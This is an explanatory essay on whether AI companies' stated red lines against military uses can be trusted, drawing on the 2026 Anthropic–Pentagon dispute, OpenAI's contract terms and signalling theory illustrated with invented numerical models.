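# Can AI Companies' Red Lines on Military Use Be Trusted?

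## What are AI companies' red lines on military use?

A red line is a use of its models that an AI company says it will not permit for any customer. These companies develop general-purpose models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The models learn from very large bodies of text and can translate, summarise, write software and analyse data for almost anyone, and armies want these abilities as much as banks do.

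Two red lines come up repeatedly. One rules out mass domestic surveillance, meaning large-scale collection or analysis of data on people in a government's own country. The other rules out fully autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Both made front-page news in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop them for the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025). The government then declared the company a supply chain risk, a finding that its products endanger government systems. A federal court overturned the ban on its models in August, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* (2026).

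### How a model reaches a military user

The most direct route to military use is a contract between the developer and the ministry. In July 2025, the Pentagon's digital and AI office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million each (CDAO, 2025). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of paperwork from these deals, which the news site The Intercept obtained by suing the government. The four companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and all four agreements provide for two-way information sharing. A developer with such a contract knows who its customer is and often has its own engineers close to the work.

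Other customers never deal with the developer, because they rent the model from a cloud provider, a company that sells computing power and software over a network. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes offering Claude through Amazon's cloud marketplaces for government buyers. Cloud firms also have their own agreements with the Pentagon. A July letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle among the eight companies with which the Pentagon announced deals on 1 May.

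Militaries can also use a model through another company's product. Palantir, a defence contractor, sells software that pulls military data together for analysts and commanders. In late 2024 Anthropic made Claude available on a Palantir platform cleared for information up to the "secret" level, according to Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*. An officer using Palantir's software may have no dealings with Anthropic, and Anthropic may know little about what the officer is doing. After US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela in January 2026, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the forces had used Claude in the raid. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Anthropic disputes that the executive's question was meant as disapproval.

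Some developers instead publish their models for anyone to download. They can do little to enforce a red line on a downloaded model, because they have no account to suspend and no traffic to inspect. The rest of this discussion covers models that a supplier still controls.

### Statement, policy, contract, safeguard

When a company "has a red line", the phrase can refer to a sentence on a website, a clause in the general terms of service, a term in a signed contract, or a piece of engineering. News coverage runs these together, and so do the companies at times. Suppose an invented developer decides that its model must never select targets for attack. It could express the ban in four ways:

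| Form | What the invented firm would write or build | Whom it binds | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | "Our models will not choose targets." | Nobody but the firm, and the firm only through its reputation | The firm, at any time |
| Usage policy | "Users may not use the service to identify, rank or recommend people or objects for attack." | Customers whose agreement includes the policy | The firm, by publishing a new version |
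| Contract term | "The Department shall not use the Model to nominate targets, as Department doctrine defines that term." | The firm and the Department | The firm and the Department together |
| Technical safeguard | The model declines to rank sites for a strike, and a filter blocks any reply that does so | Nobody in law, though it acts on every request that passes through it | Whoever runs the system |

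A company's public red line can easily differ from the terms of its contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states a red line against using its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems, then quotes the contract a few paragraphs later. The contract lets the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. The public red line has no such condition. OpenAI answers that it doesn't rely on the contract alone, because it also runs its own safeguards and has cleared staff monitoring the deployment. That may be right, but someone who read only the three-line summary of the red lines would not learn about the condition in the contract.

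Usage policies can also look stricter than the terms a government has signed. In its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic reserves the right to sign government contracts that tailor the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. Read without that exception, the policy seems to bar armies from using Claude for anything near combat. It forbids customers to develop or operate software for weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", and forbids tracking people without their consent, a ban that includes "battlefield management".

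Outsiders cannot easily tell how far that tailoring goes. In *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a help page dated 16 March, Anthropic gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what it may allow and says its other restrictions, including those on the design or use of weapons, remain. But less than three weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had written in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the Pentagon was already using Claude for operational planning and cyber operations, and that the company was asking for only two exceptions. The most likely explanation is that the Pentagon's contract departed further from the public policy than the help page suggests. Either way, only those two exceptions are red lines in the sense used here, because Anthropic can waive the usage policy's weapons ban for a particular customer.

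In a letter to Amnesty International of 12 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) similarly describes its usage policies as restrictions on commercial users and treats its Pentagon work separately, as a matter of contract terms, technical guardrails and embedded staff.

Developers use several kinds of technical safeguards. They train models to refuse certain requests, and they run classifiers, separate programs that label a request or reply as allowed or forbidden and can block it. They can also choose where a model runs. OpenAI keeps its model on cloud servers and will not install it on "edge" devices, the computers inside a drone or a vehicle. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model to run on such a device.

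Safeguards are negotiable. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", though whether the final contract includes that wording is disputed. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found the clause in contract papers that the government had released. OpenAI replied that the document was a draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the signed agreement does not contain it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours.

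The difference between the four forms matters when, for example, a contractor builds the invented firm's model into a product. An analyst uploads a month of drone footage reports and asks the model which buildings have the most vehicle traffic at night. A separate program, which the contractor wrote, merges the model's answer with other data and produces a ranked list of sites to strike, and a commander approves the list.

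The firm can claim that its public statement holds, since its model chose nothing. An outsider might say that the analyst broke the usage policy, because the model helped to "identify" objects for attack. Whether anyone broke the contract depends on how Department doctrine defines nominating a target. The filter, the only form of the ban that acts automatically, missed this use because neither the question nor the answer mentioned an attack. The four forms of the ban therefore lead to three or four different verdicts on the same afternoon's work.

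### Which uses are in dispute

Most military work for these models is routine, such as translating documents, planning shipments, forecasting when equipment will need repair, and sorting intelligence reports. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Harvard study group's white paper, also lists war games and the drafting of possible strategies. The large American developers that sell to the Pentagon accept this kind of work, as well as intelligence analysis and operational planning. Amodei said in a CBS News interview, cited in PPC Land's *Anthropic's CEO drew two red lines*, that Anthropic already supports roughly 98 to 99 percent of potential applications. That is the company's own estimate, and it doesn't measure military value, so the remaining one or two percent could include the uses that commanders want most.

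AI developers disagree with the Pentagon, and sometimes with one another, over limits on domestic surveillance and on the use of force without a human decision. OpenAI adds a third limit, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. Hardly anyone in the dispute explicitly defends mass domestic surveillance. In its talks with Anthropic, the Pentagon argued that a supplier should accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows, with no further limits from the supplier. Much of the dispute is therefore over who sets the limits.

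Target selection is a good test case because it falls between the accepted uses and the disputed ones. Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control pointed Scientific American to Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that reportedly generate long target lists for a human operator to approve. Because a human signs off, they fall outside the narrow definition of a fully autonomous weapon, even though software does most of the choosing. No large developer in this group has stated a red line against that arrangement as such. In its July 2026 principles for national security work, OpenAI says targeting uses are "not categorically disallowed" and promises closer scrutiny of systems that automate much of the process. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, Google's classified contract restricts target selection that lacks appropriate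 human oversight and control. The invented firm's flat ban would be stricter than either policy.

### Who is listening

A red line has several audiences, and they do not want to hear the same thing.

Red lines have at least two audiences within government. Military buyers want to know whether the tool will work when needed, which is the concern behind a request for minimal refusals, and whether the supplier might object during an operation. Legislators want to know what limits exist. Senator Warren's office complained that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about contractual guardrails, and a senator who cannot see the contract has little to go on except the company's public statement. People in other countries want to know whether the limits protect them, since a ban on *domestic* surveillance covers only a government's own population.

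Users want to know what sort of company they are paying, and perhaps whether their data could end up in a government's hands. Business customers have a more practical worry about whether the service will still be available next quarter. When the Pentagon moved against Anthropic, the company addressed that worry in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). It told commercial customers that nothing would change for them, and told defence contractors that, in its reading of the law, only their Pentagon work would be affected.

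Staff want to know what they are helping to build, and whether anyone will tell them if it changes. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left Google DeepMind in 2026 over its military work. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned the same year, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little visibility into them. Skilled researchers can find other jobs, so companies take this audience seriously. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says the company held company-wide listening sessions before publishing its principles.

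Investors want to know how much a company's red lines could cost it. The Pentagon award is capped at $200 million, less than one percent of the $30 billion that Anthropic raised in February 2026. Anthropic could lose more from business customers, who made up about 80 percent of its revenue at that time, if some of them also sell to the military and decide that Claude is more trouble than it is worth.

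Rivals want to know whether a company will keep to its red lines. If one company refuses a job and another takes it, the refusal shifts revenue to the competitor and may change little else. When OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement, it said it had asked the government to offer the same terms to every lab and hoped more labs would consider them.

A red line firm enough to keep researchers from leaving may also be firm enough to lose a military contract, so a company that must satisfy both its researchers and the military has a reason to choose wording that each can interpret its own way. Vague wording isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith, though, because some of these terms are hard to define even when a company tries to be precise.

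### Meaning it, and holding to it

Whether an AI company's red lines on military use can be trusted depends on whether the company means what it says and whether it would keep to it if its incentives changed.

Whether a company's promise lasts doesn't depend only on whether its leaders mean it. Suppose a firm's founders sincerely abhor machine targeting and promise not to support it. Ten years later, they have sold their shares, a new board runs the company, and one defence customer supplies a third of its revenue. The promise fails even though the founders made it honestly. Another firm's managers may not care either way, but if they have signed a contract that bans target selection and let an outside body monitor compliance, their promise may well last.

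A company can also change a red line without being dishonest. Amodei's objection to mass domestic surveillance rests on democratic values, whatever the state of the technology, but his objection to fully autonomous weapons depends on current limitations. He wrote that such weapons may prove critical for national defence, but that today's systems are not reliable enough to power them and the proper guardrails don't exist yet. If reliability and oversight improved, Anthropic could drop that red line without contradicting itself. OpenAI likewise wrote in its principles that how it carries out its commitments may change with capabilities, risks and experience. If a company gives its reasons in advance, outsiders can at least check whether those reasons still apply when it changes a red line.

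Judging whether a company means its promise takes different evidence from judging whether the promise would survive a change of incentives. Outsiders can't observe a company's present intentions, so they have to infer them from what it says and does, and above all from what it gives up by doing so. Signalling theory studies this kind of inference. Whether the promise would survive a change of incentives depends much more on contracts, who controls the running model, the law, and how much the company stands to lose by giving way.

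## When does a public promise tell us anything about a company?

A public promise tells outsiders something about a company when a company with other intentions would not have made it. Suppose two AI developers publish the same red line against fully autonomous weapons. One is sincere and would turn the work down at any price, while the other is opportunistic and would do it if it paid. Outsiders can't tell the two apart from their promises. But if publishing the red line would leave the opportunistic company worse off, it won't publish one, and outsiders can conclude that a company with a red line is sincere.

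Economists call an act or statement a signal when others use it to infer something they can't see. The theory began with employers and job applicants, and political scientists later applied it to threats between states.

### Spence on the job market

Employers can't see how productive an applicant will be, and may need months after hiring to find out. They can see things the applicant chose, such as education. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Spence asked when employers can learn anything from such choices.

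Spence's numerical example has two groups of applicants, worth 1 and 2 to the employer. Education adds nothing to anyone's productivity. Each unit of education costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group 0.5, counting effort as well as money. Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least 1.5 units is worth 2 and everyone else is worth 1, and pays accordingly. A less productive applicant who got 1.5 units would earn 2 at a cost of 1.5, leaving 0.5, so he does better to skip education and earn 1. A more productive applicant would get the same education at a cost of 0.75, leaving 1.25, so she studies. Both groups behave as the employer expected, so the employer has no reason to change the belief. Spence called this an equilibrium, and it holds for any cut-off between 1 and 2 units.

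Education can signal a quality that employers want because it is easier to get for people who have that quality. Similarly, a red line can signal sincerity if an opportunistic firm would lose more by promising it than a sincere firm would. This can happen because the sincere firm gives up nothing it wanted, while the opportunistic firm must either give up a contract it would have liked or risk being caught breaking the promise.

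Spence showed that this condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a signal of the right size must also exist. If applicants could buy only one or three units of education, one unit would be too little to distinguish the productive group and three would be too expensive for anyone. An AI company is in a similar position if it can only publish a paragraph on its website or give up government work altogether.

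A signal can also become useless because everyone sends it. Suppose half the applicants are less productive, and the employer assumes anyone with under 0.4 units of education is certain to be worth 1 and pays everyone else the average, 1.5. Both groups then buy 0.4 units, because after the cost of education the less productive are left with 1.1 and the more productive with 1.3, while any applicant without it would get only 1. The employer learns nothing. Spence described such requirements as "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". Published AI principles could become equally uninformative if customers came to distrust any developer without them.

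Applicants in Spence's job market look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, whereas a handful of AI developers deal with the same governments and customers year after year. Reputation can therefore help make their promises credible, as tuition fees help make a degree credible in his example. However, Spence's employer eventually sees how the new worker performs, while outsiders may never see how an army uses a model, so a mistaken belief about the supplier can last much longer.

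### Crawford and Sobel on cheap talk

Most red lines start as written statements. A statement is cheap talk if a company can make it and abandon it without penalty, so a company could make it whatever its intentions. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on the sender's message, with consequences for both. In the model, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth, and the ranges get finer as the two sides' interests get closer.

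A standard example of their model can be applied to a company and the public. Suppose the company knows how strictly it will keep its limits, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the public considers every value equally likely. The public wants its trust to match the company's true value, while the company wants trust 0.1 higher. If the public took precise numbers at face value, a company at 0.6 would report 0.7, so the public can't rely on them.

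The company can still credibly place itself in one of two bands, below 0.3 or above it. The public responds with trust of 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each band. A company at exactly 0.3 would like trust of 0.4, which lies halfway between those two responses, so it gains nothing by shading its answer, and companies on either side of it prefer the honest one. If the company wanted 0.25 more trust than it deserved, or anything beyond that, the public would learn nothing at all from its statements. (These figures assume that each side's loss grows with the square of the error.)

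So talk alone may support no more than a rough statement, even from a fairly honest company. How much a statement tells people also depends on whether they share the company's interests. A developer and a general both lose if a model fails in battle, so the general can more easily believe a warning that today's systems aren't reliable enough to fire weapons than a statement about which contracts the developer would refuse on principle. An opportunistic firm wants both public trust and the contracts its limits forbid. Its interests are so far from those of people who want the limits kept that they should learn almost nothing from its promises alone.

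Companies also make promises through more than one channel. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, extended the model to senders who can talk freely through one channel but are penalized for misreporting through another. A company's blog post is close to the first kind of channel, while a signed contract or testimony to a legislature is closer to the second. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, applied signalling theory to AI developers and argued that statements of ethical commitment signal ethical intent only if the companies that make them reliably behave better than those that don't.

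### Fearon on tying hands and sinking costs

Governments in a crisis have the same problem as companies with a red line, because a state that would back down has reason to sound as if it wouldn't. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways a leader can be believed. A leader can tie hands by doing something that brings a penalty only if the leader fails to follow through. The usual example is a public threat that voters will remember, and political scientists call the resulting punishment audience costs. Or a leader can sink costs by spending money now on something such as a troop movement, whatever happens afterwards. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying hands, but this carries a greater risk of war.

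Tying hands changes what it will be in a leader's interest to do later, while sinking costs leaves those incentives unchanged and only shows how much the outcome already matters to the leader. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clearing up a confusion between commitment and signalling that ran through earlier work. A company's sunk costs are evidence that it means its red line, while tied hands are a reason to expect it to hold to the red line even if it stops meaning it.

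Acts that signal commitment usually involve both an immediate loss and a stronger incentive to follow through. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising an army costs money whatever happens and also improves the odds of winning a war. When he modelled both effects together, bluffing became possible in equilibrium, unlike in models with only one of them. A company that turns down a defence contract likewise loses revenue at once and gains a reputation it would not want to lose, and observers can't easily tell how much each effect contributes to its later good behaviour.

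A company partly controls how much it would lose by breaking a public promise. Trager, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, found that the punishment a president faces for backing down depends on the president's earlier wording. If customers and employees react as voters do, a chief executive who says "never" risks more by backing down than one who says "we have no current plans", and outsiders can see that difference in the wording.

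### Four kinds of costly signal

A costly signal is one that a firm without the claimed intention would be unwilling to send because of what it would lose. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek noticed that Fearon's two methods differ in whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and in whether the cost depends on what the sender then does. These differences allow four combinations. Fearon had covered two, and Quek named the others installment costs and reducible costs. In 2023, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions*. The examples in the table adapt them to a red line on military use.

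| Kind | When the company pays | Does keeping the promise change the cost? | An AI company's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes. It pays only if it breaks the promise | The chief executive promises publicly that the model will never direct a fully autonomous weapon, and staff and customers would leave if it did |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | The company builds a test site to find out whether its model would help with mass domestic surveillance |
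| Installment costs | Later, in stages | No | The company signs up to pay outside auditors every year to check its government deployments |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes. It recovers money by keeping the promise | The company deposits a sum with a neutral party and gets it back when the contract ends without a breach |

CSET's examples of reducible costs are milder than a deposit. They include spending on models whose reasoning people can interpret, which costs money at the start but can recover some of that money later. The auditors in the table show a weakness of installment costs, since the company can cancel their contract in the second year unless something forces it to keep paying. Quek observes that installment costs may need tied hands to support them.

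Quek also tested whether people respond differently to the four kinds of signal. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory, and rated from 0 to 6 how likely it was to carry out the threat. Different groups read that the signal had cost the country 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. For sunk costs, the average ratings were 3.42, 2.99 and 4.27, so only the large cost made the threat more believable. Tied hands showed the same pattern, and installment costs showed a weaker version of it. Reducible costs were the only kind for which ratings rose at each step, from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95.

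Those respondents were judging threats between imaginary countries, which differ from a software company's promise of restraint. Still, the results give us reason to doubt that small gestures, such as a modest grant to an ethics institute, will convince anyone. They also give us reason to take deposits and refunds seriously, even though both are rare.

### When an opportunistic firm copies the pledge

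A small model shows how the costs and benefits of a red line combine. It needs five quantities:

- R is the goodwill the pledge earns, in money: easier hiring, loyal customers, friendlier legislators.
- q is the chance that a customer later offers the forbidden work.
- V is what that work would be worth to the company.
- P is the penalty the company suffers if outsiders discover that it broke the pledge.
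- d is the chance that they discover it.

An opportunistic firm that makes no pledge simply takes the forbidden work if a customer offers it. If it pledges, it collects R and waits. When an offer comes, it has two options. It can refuse, which costs it V. Or it can take the work in breach of its promise, which costs it P with probability d, or dP on average. It will choose whichever is cheaper, so an offer costs it the smaller of V and dP. The offer comes only with probability q, and the firm therefore pledges if

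R > q × min(V, dP).

The sincere firm would refuse the work anyway. The pledge costs it nothing, and it pledges whenever R is above zero.

In an example with invented numbers, R is $10 million, q is 0.3, V is $100 million and P is $150 million. If outsiders would discover only one breach in five (d = 0.2), the average penalty for a breach is $30 million. That is less than the $100 million the work is worth, so the firm would break its promise if it got the chance. Pledging has an expected cost of 0.3 × $30 million, or $9 million, which is less than the $10 million it gains in goodwill, so the firm pledges. The sincere firm pledges too, so the pledge doesn't help outsiders tell the two apart.

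If outsiders would discover four breaches in five (d = 0.8), the average penalty for a breach is 120. The opportunistic firm would rather refuse the work and lose 100, so its expected loss from pledging is 0.3 × 100, or 30. That is three times the goodwill it would gain, so it doesn't pledge, and any company that does pledge is sincere. With these numbers, the opportunistic firm stops pledging when the detection rate passes about 22 percent, where its expected loss equals the goodwill of 10.

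The goodwill matters as much as the penalty. The next table adds a case in which the pledge earns 40.

| Goodwill (R) | Chance of discovery (d) | Expected cost of pledging to the opportunistic firm | What the opportunistic firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 9 | Pledges, and breaks the promise if offered the work |
| 10 | 0.8 | 30 | Does not pledge |
| 40 | 0.2 | 9 | Pledges, and breaks the promise if offered the work |
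| 40 | 0.8 | 30 | Pledges, and refuses the work |

With goodwill of 40, no penalty for breaking the pledge can deter the opportunistic firm from making it. The firm can always keep its word, so it can never lose more than qV, which is 30, by pledging. A red line is therefore weak evidence of sincerity if it brings in more through recruitment, sales and good press than the forbidden contracts were likely to bring, because a company with no objection to those contracts would publish it too.

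In the last row, though, the public can rely on a promise without knowing the firm's motives. The opportunistic firm pledges for the money, then refuses the work because it would lose more by breaking its word than it would gain from the work. That may be good enough for someone who only cares whether a model ends up in a weapon.

The chance of a military offer, q, also matters. If q is 0.05, pledging costs the opportunistic firm at most 5 on average, so it will copy a pledge worth 10 however good the detection is. We therefore learn little about a company from promises it makes before any army wants its product, even if they are sincere.

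### Adding costs to the pledge

At the lower detection rate, a company can prove its sincerity by taking on an extra cost. In the first row of the table, copying the pledge leaves the opportunistic firm 1 ahead. If making the pledge properly also requires spending 2 on a test site, that firm ends up 1 behind and doesn't pledge, while the sincere firm is still 8 ahead. A deposit of 50, lost along with the penalty of 150 if a breach is detected, also works. It raises the average loss from a breach from 30 to 40 and the expected cost of pledging from 9 to 12. The opportunistic firm would then lose more than it gains in goodwill, while the sincere firm gets its deposit back.

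Sunk costs don't show that a firm is sincere, however, if an opportunist has more to gain from being trusted. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) makes this argument about states. It considers how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, and concludes that sunk costs are a poor way to do so. An aggressive state would gladly accept them, since being left alone until it became dominant would be worth far more to it than to a restrained state.

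A company can be in the same position. Suppose the pledge attracts the best researchers, and the army wants the model only because their work made it good. In the example, the pledge now creates the 0.3 chance of an offer. At a detection rate of 0.2, the opportunistic firm gains 10 in goodwill plus 0.3 × (100 − 30) from the work it hopes to do in breach of its promise, for a total of 31. The sincere firm gains only the 10 in goodwill, so a rising sunk cost would deter it long before deterring the opportunistic firm. A deposit or a heavier penalty for breach still works, because it burdens only the firm that intends to break its promise.

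### How an observer should update

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. Let p be the probability an observer gives to a company's being sincere before it pledges, a the chance that a sincere firm pledges and b the chance that an opportunistic firm does. After seeing the pledge, the observer should believe that the company is sincere with probability

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

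Suppose the observer starts at 50 percent. When d is 0.2, both kinds of firm pledge, so a and b are both 1 and the observer stays at 50 percent. When d is 0.8, the opportunistic firm never pledges, so b is 0 and a pledge should make the observer certain that the firm is not opportunistic. An observer who doesn't know the detection rate, and thinks 0.2 and 0.8 equally likely, should set b at one half, which gives two thirds. So even someone who understands the company's incentives fairly well may have to settle for moderate confidence.

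A clean record is only weak evidence that a firm's promise is sincere. Suppose sincere and opportunistic firms both make the pledge, a customer offers the prohibited work three times in ten, and outsiders discover one breach in five. A sincere firm would certainly have a clean record, but an opportunistic firm would have one 94 percent of the time. An observer who initially put the chance that the firm was sincere at 50 percent should raise it to only about 52. If the observer knows that a customer did offer the work, the figure rises to 56. Even when a firm has had a strong incentive to break its promise, its record is informative only to the extent that outsiders can find out what it did.

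The model treats goodwill as fixed, but goodwill depends on what people believe. Suppose the public gives goodwill of 10 to a company it is sure is sincere, and proportionately less as its doubts grow. If every opportunistic firm pledged, the public would be only 50 percent sure that a company that pledged was sincere. A pledge would then earn 5, less than the 9 it costs to copy. If no opportunistic firm pledged, a pledge would earn 10, and copying would be worthwhile again. The goodwill equals the cost when about one opportunistic firm in nine pledges, because the public is then 90 percent sure that any company that pledges is sincere. If the public discounts promises properly, they can be good evidence even when detection is poor.

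That result depends on the public continuing to learn. In Spence's model, employers correct their beliefs with each new group of workers. But when four in five breaches stay hidden, the public sees few of them and may keep giving a pledge its full 10 in goodwill long after opportunistic firms have started to copy it.

### Changing leaders

A company is a coalition of founders, engineers, salespeople and investors, and the balance among them shifts. The analysis so far has instead treated it as one person with fixed aims. Patell and Guest call the corresponding problem among states "type shift". Standard signalling models assume that the sender's hidden character stays the same, so a signal that would be conclusive under that assumption can mislead when the people in charge change or change their minds. Patell and Guest also describe a "power shift" problem, in which the stakes grow until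 a penalty that once looked severe no longer matters.

In the example, suppose a firm shows it is sincere by pledging when d is 0.8. Then a new board takes over, one willing to do the forbidden work. Breaking the promise would cost 120 on average and the work is worth 100, so the board keeps the promise. If the army comes to want the model more and offers 200, the board breaks it.

The new board can also withdraw the red line openly by publishing a new policy, which will probably cost it less than being caught breaking the pledge. This option affects a firm's decision to pledge in the first place. If an open withdrawal would cost only 30, an offer will never cost an opportunistic firm more than 30, so its expected cost of pledging falls to 9. It will then copy the pledge even when d is 0.8.

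The theorists mostly turn from signals of character to arrangements that bind whoever is in charge. Patell and Guest recommend combining several measures, none of which they consider sufficient alone, such as renewing assurances regularly, so that a change of aims shows up early, and placing assets in escrow with a third party, to be forfeited if the promiser breaks its word. More speculatively, they discuss "foreclosure guarantees", which would remove the forbidden option altogether, for instance by building AI systems that won't carry it out. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make models refuse reliably, and that anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), including the company that built it, can cheaply undo its training to refuse.

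In one respect, companies are an easier case than states. Patell and Guest worry that a dominant country could become too powerful for anyone to punish, but even a very successful company still has to deal with courts, customers and employees.

Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* sets a more modest standard. Outsiders should be confident that they would see signs early enough to act if a developer's plans turned harmful. He proposes paying whistleblowers who report that a developer's claims are false. In the model, this raises d, the probability that a breach is discovered.

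Rosenstock answers the complaint that a company has no single mind differently, arguing that a signal doesn't need an intention behind it. If companies that accept independent audits behave better, accepting an audit is informative, whether the chief executive believes in audits, the legal department insisted on one or the company copied a rival. Outsiders need a stable link between the visible act and the company's conduct, and they can look for one without settling what the company "really" wants.

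### Penalties that are hard to measure

Nobody can look up P or d for an actual company, and the evidence that audiences punish broken promises is contested even for governments. Quek cites a study of a dozen great-power crises that found little sign that audience costs were crucial in any of them. These costs are hard to observe partly because leaders who expect heavy punishment avoid making threats they might have to abandon, so the punishment never happens. Companies with a lot to lose probably avoid promises they might have to break for the same reason.

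Exact values matter less than they seem to, because the model's conclusion depends only on whether the penalty for a breach exceeds a threshold. With the other numbers unchanged, the opportunistic firm stays out if the penalty exceeds 42 at a detection rate of 0.8, or 167 at a rate of 0.2. An observer who knows only that the penalty is between 50 and 150 can therefore conclude that the firm stays out at the higher rate but not at the lower one. That observer would do better to find out how likely detection is than to refine the estimate of the penalty. If the plausible range includes the threshold, the observer can't tell whether the pledge means anything.

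Penalties for breaking a pledge can be too high, though. Red lines are vague in borderline cases, so a sincere firm may worry about being accused of a breach it didn't commit. Suppose a pledge is worth 10 to the firm and the penalty for a breach is 150. If the chance of a damaging false accusation is 5 percent, the expected loss is 7.5, and the pledge is still worth making. At 8 percent the expected loss is 12, and the sincere firm won't make the pledge. Clearer wording would help the firm more than a larger penalty because it makes false accusations less likely.

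### Misread signals

A sacrifice only works as a signal if people understand what the company gave up and why. CSET warns that signals can be noisy, that some are unintentional, and that commercial firms may think about costs differently from governments. A developer might lose a defence contract because its bid was too expensive and be credited with acting on principle. Another might refuse a contract on principle, but officials might decide it is an unreliable supplier, investors might see the refusal as advertising, and its engineers might think it was responding to their concerns.

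People may also believe statements too readily. In the sunk-cost version of Quek's experiment, 54 percent of those who read about a threat that had cost nothing still found it credible. If the public believes AI companies' statements as readily, an opportunistic firm gains goodwill just by making them, without facing the skepticism that would have kept it honest.

CSET advises leaders in government and industry to make signals part of a coherent strategy, and argues that commitments on AI are easier to believe when the two groups' messages are compatible. It also recommends that policymakers include signals in exercises with allies and competitors, so that people learn what the other side's signals are supposed to mean before a crisis. It adds that signals sent together can reinforce or contradict one another. OpenAI's signals about its Pentagon agreement contradicted each other, because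 the company's announcement stated the limit on autonomous weapons without the condition attached to it in the contract. The contract deserves the most weight in judging how much that red line reveals about the company, because it would have been harder to write insincerely.

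## What exactly do the stated red lines forbid?

Each red line is clear in extreme cases and vague elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI both rule out weapons that find and kill people with no human taking part, and spying on the American population in bulk. Their red lines don't prevent an army from using a model to suggest targets for a human to approve, or protect foreigners abroad from surveillance. Many cases in between depend on the meaning of a single word, such as "fully", "mass" or "intentionally".

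### The current wording

Anthropic has worded its two limits in more than one way, and the versions differ slightly in what they forbid. In February, Amodei named "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons", and defined the latter as weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets. In its March court complaint, the company referred to "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. A ban on domestic surveillance protects a Brazilian student in Chicago, but a ban on surveillance of Americans may not. An American in Berlin is protected by the second ban but may not be by the first. A drone that destroys unstaffed radar stations without human input is a fully autonomous weapon, but it is hard to call it lethal.

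In *The Situation*, a column for the legal site Lawfare, Wittes (2026) supported Anthropic's lawsuit but complained that the company hadn't made either limit clear. The drafts that Anthropic exchanged with the Pentagon may have been more precise. Amodei sent officials a detailed explanation of his proposed guardrails on 15 January, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in which Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found largely for Anthropic.

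OpenAI reworded its limits several times around the signing of its Pentagon agreement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, first said that he would exclude uses "such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons", as quoted in the LessWrong post *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines*. The word "offensive" left out weapons that defend a base or a ship. OpenAI then published its three red lines. Like the contract's limit on autonomous weapons, its limit on high-stakes automated decisions is conditional. It bars the system from taking over these decisions only where existing rules already require a human to approve them. For example, if no rule requires a person to approve a score that determines which travellers get searched, the contract doesn't require it either.

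On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

The other large developers have committed themselves to less, or to something different:

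- Google no longer has a general ban on weapons or surveillance work in its AI principles, though its classified contract reportedly restricts target selection without appropriate human oversight.
- Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in September 2025 that the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country. That is wider than the limits at Anthropic and OpenAI, which stop at Americans or at the border.
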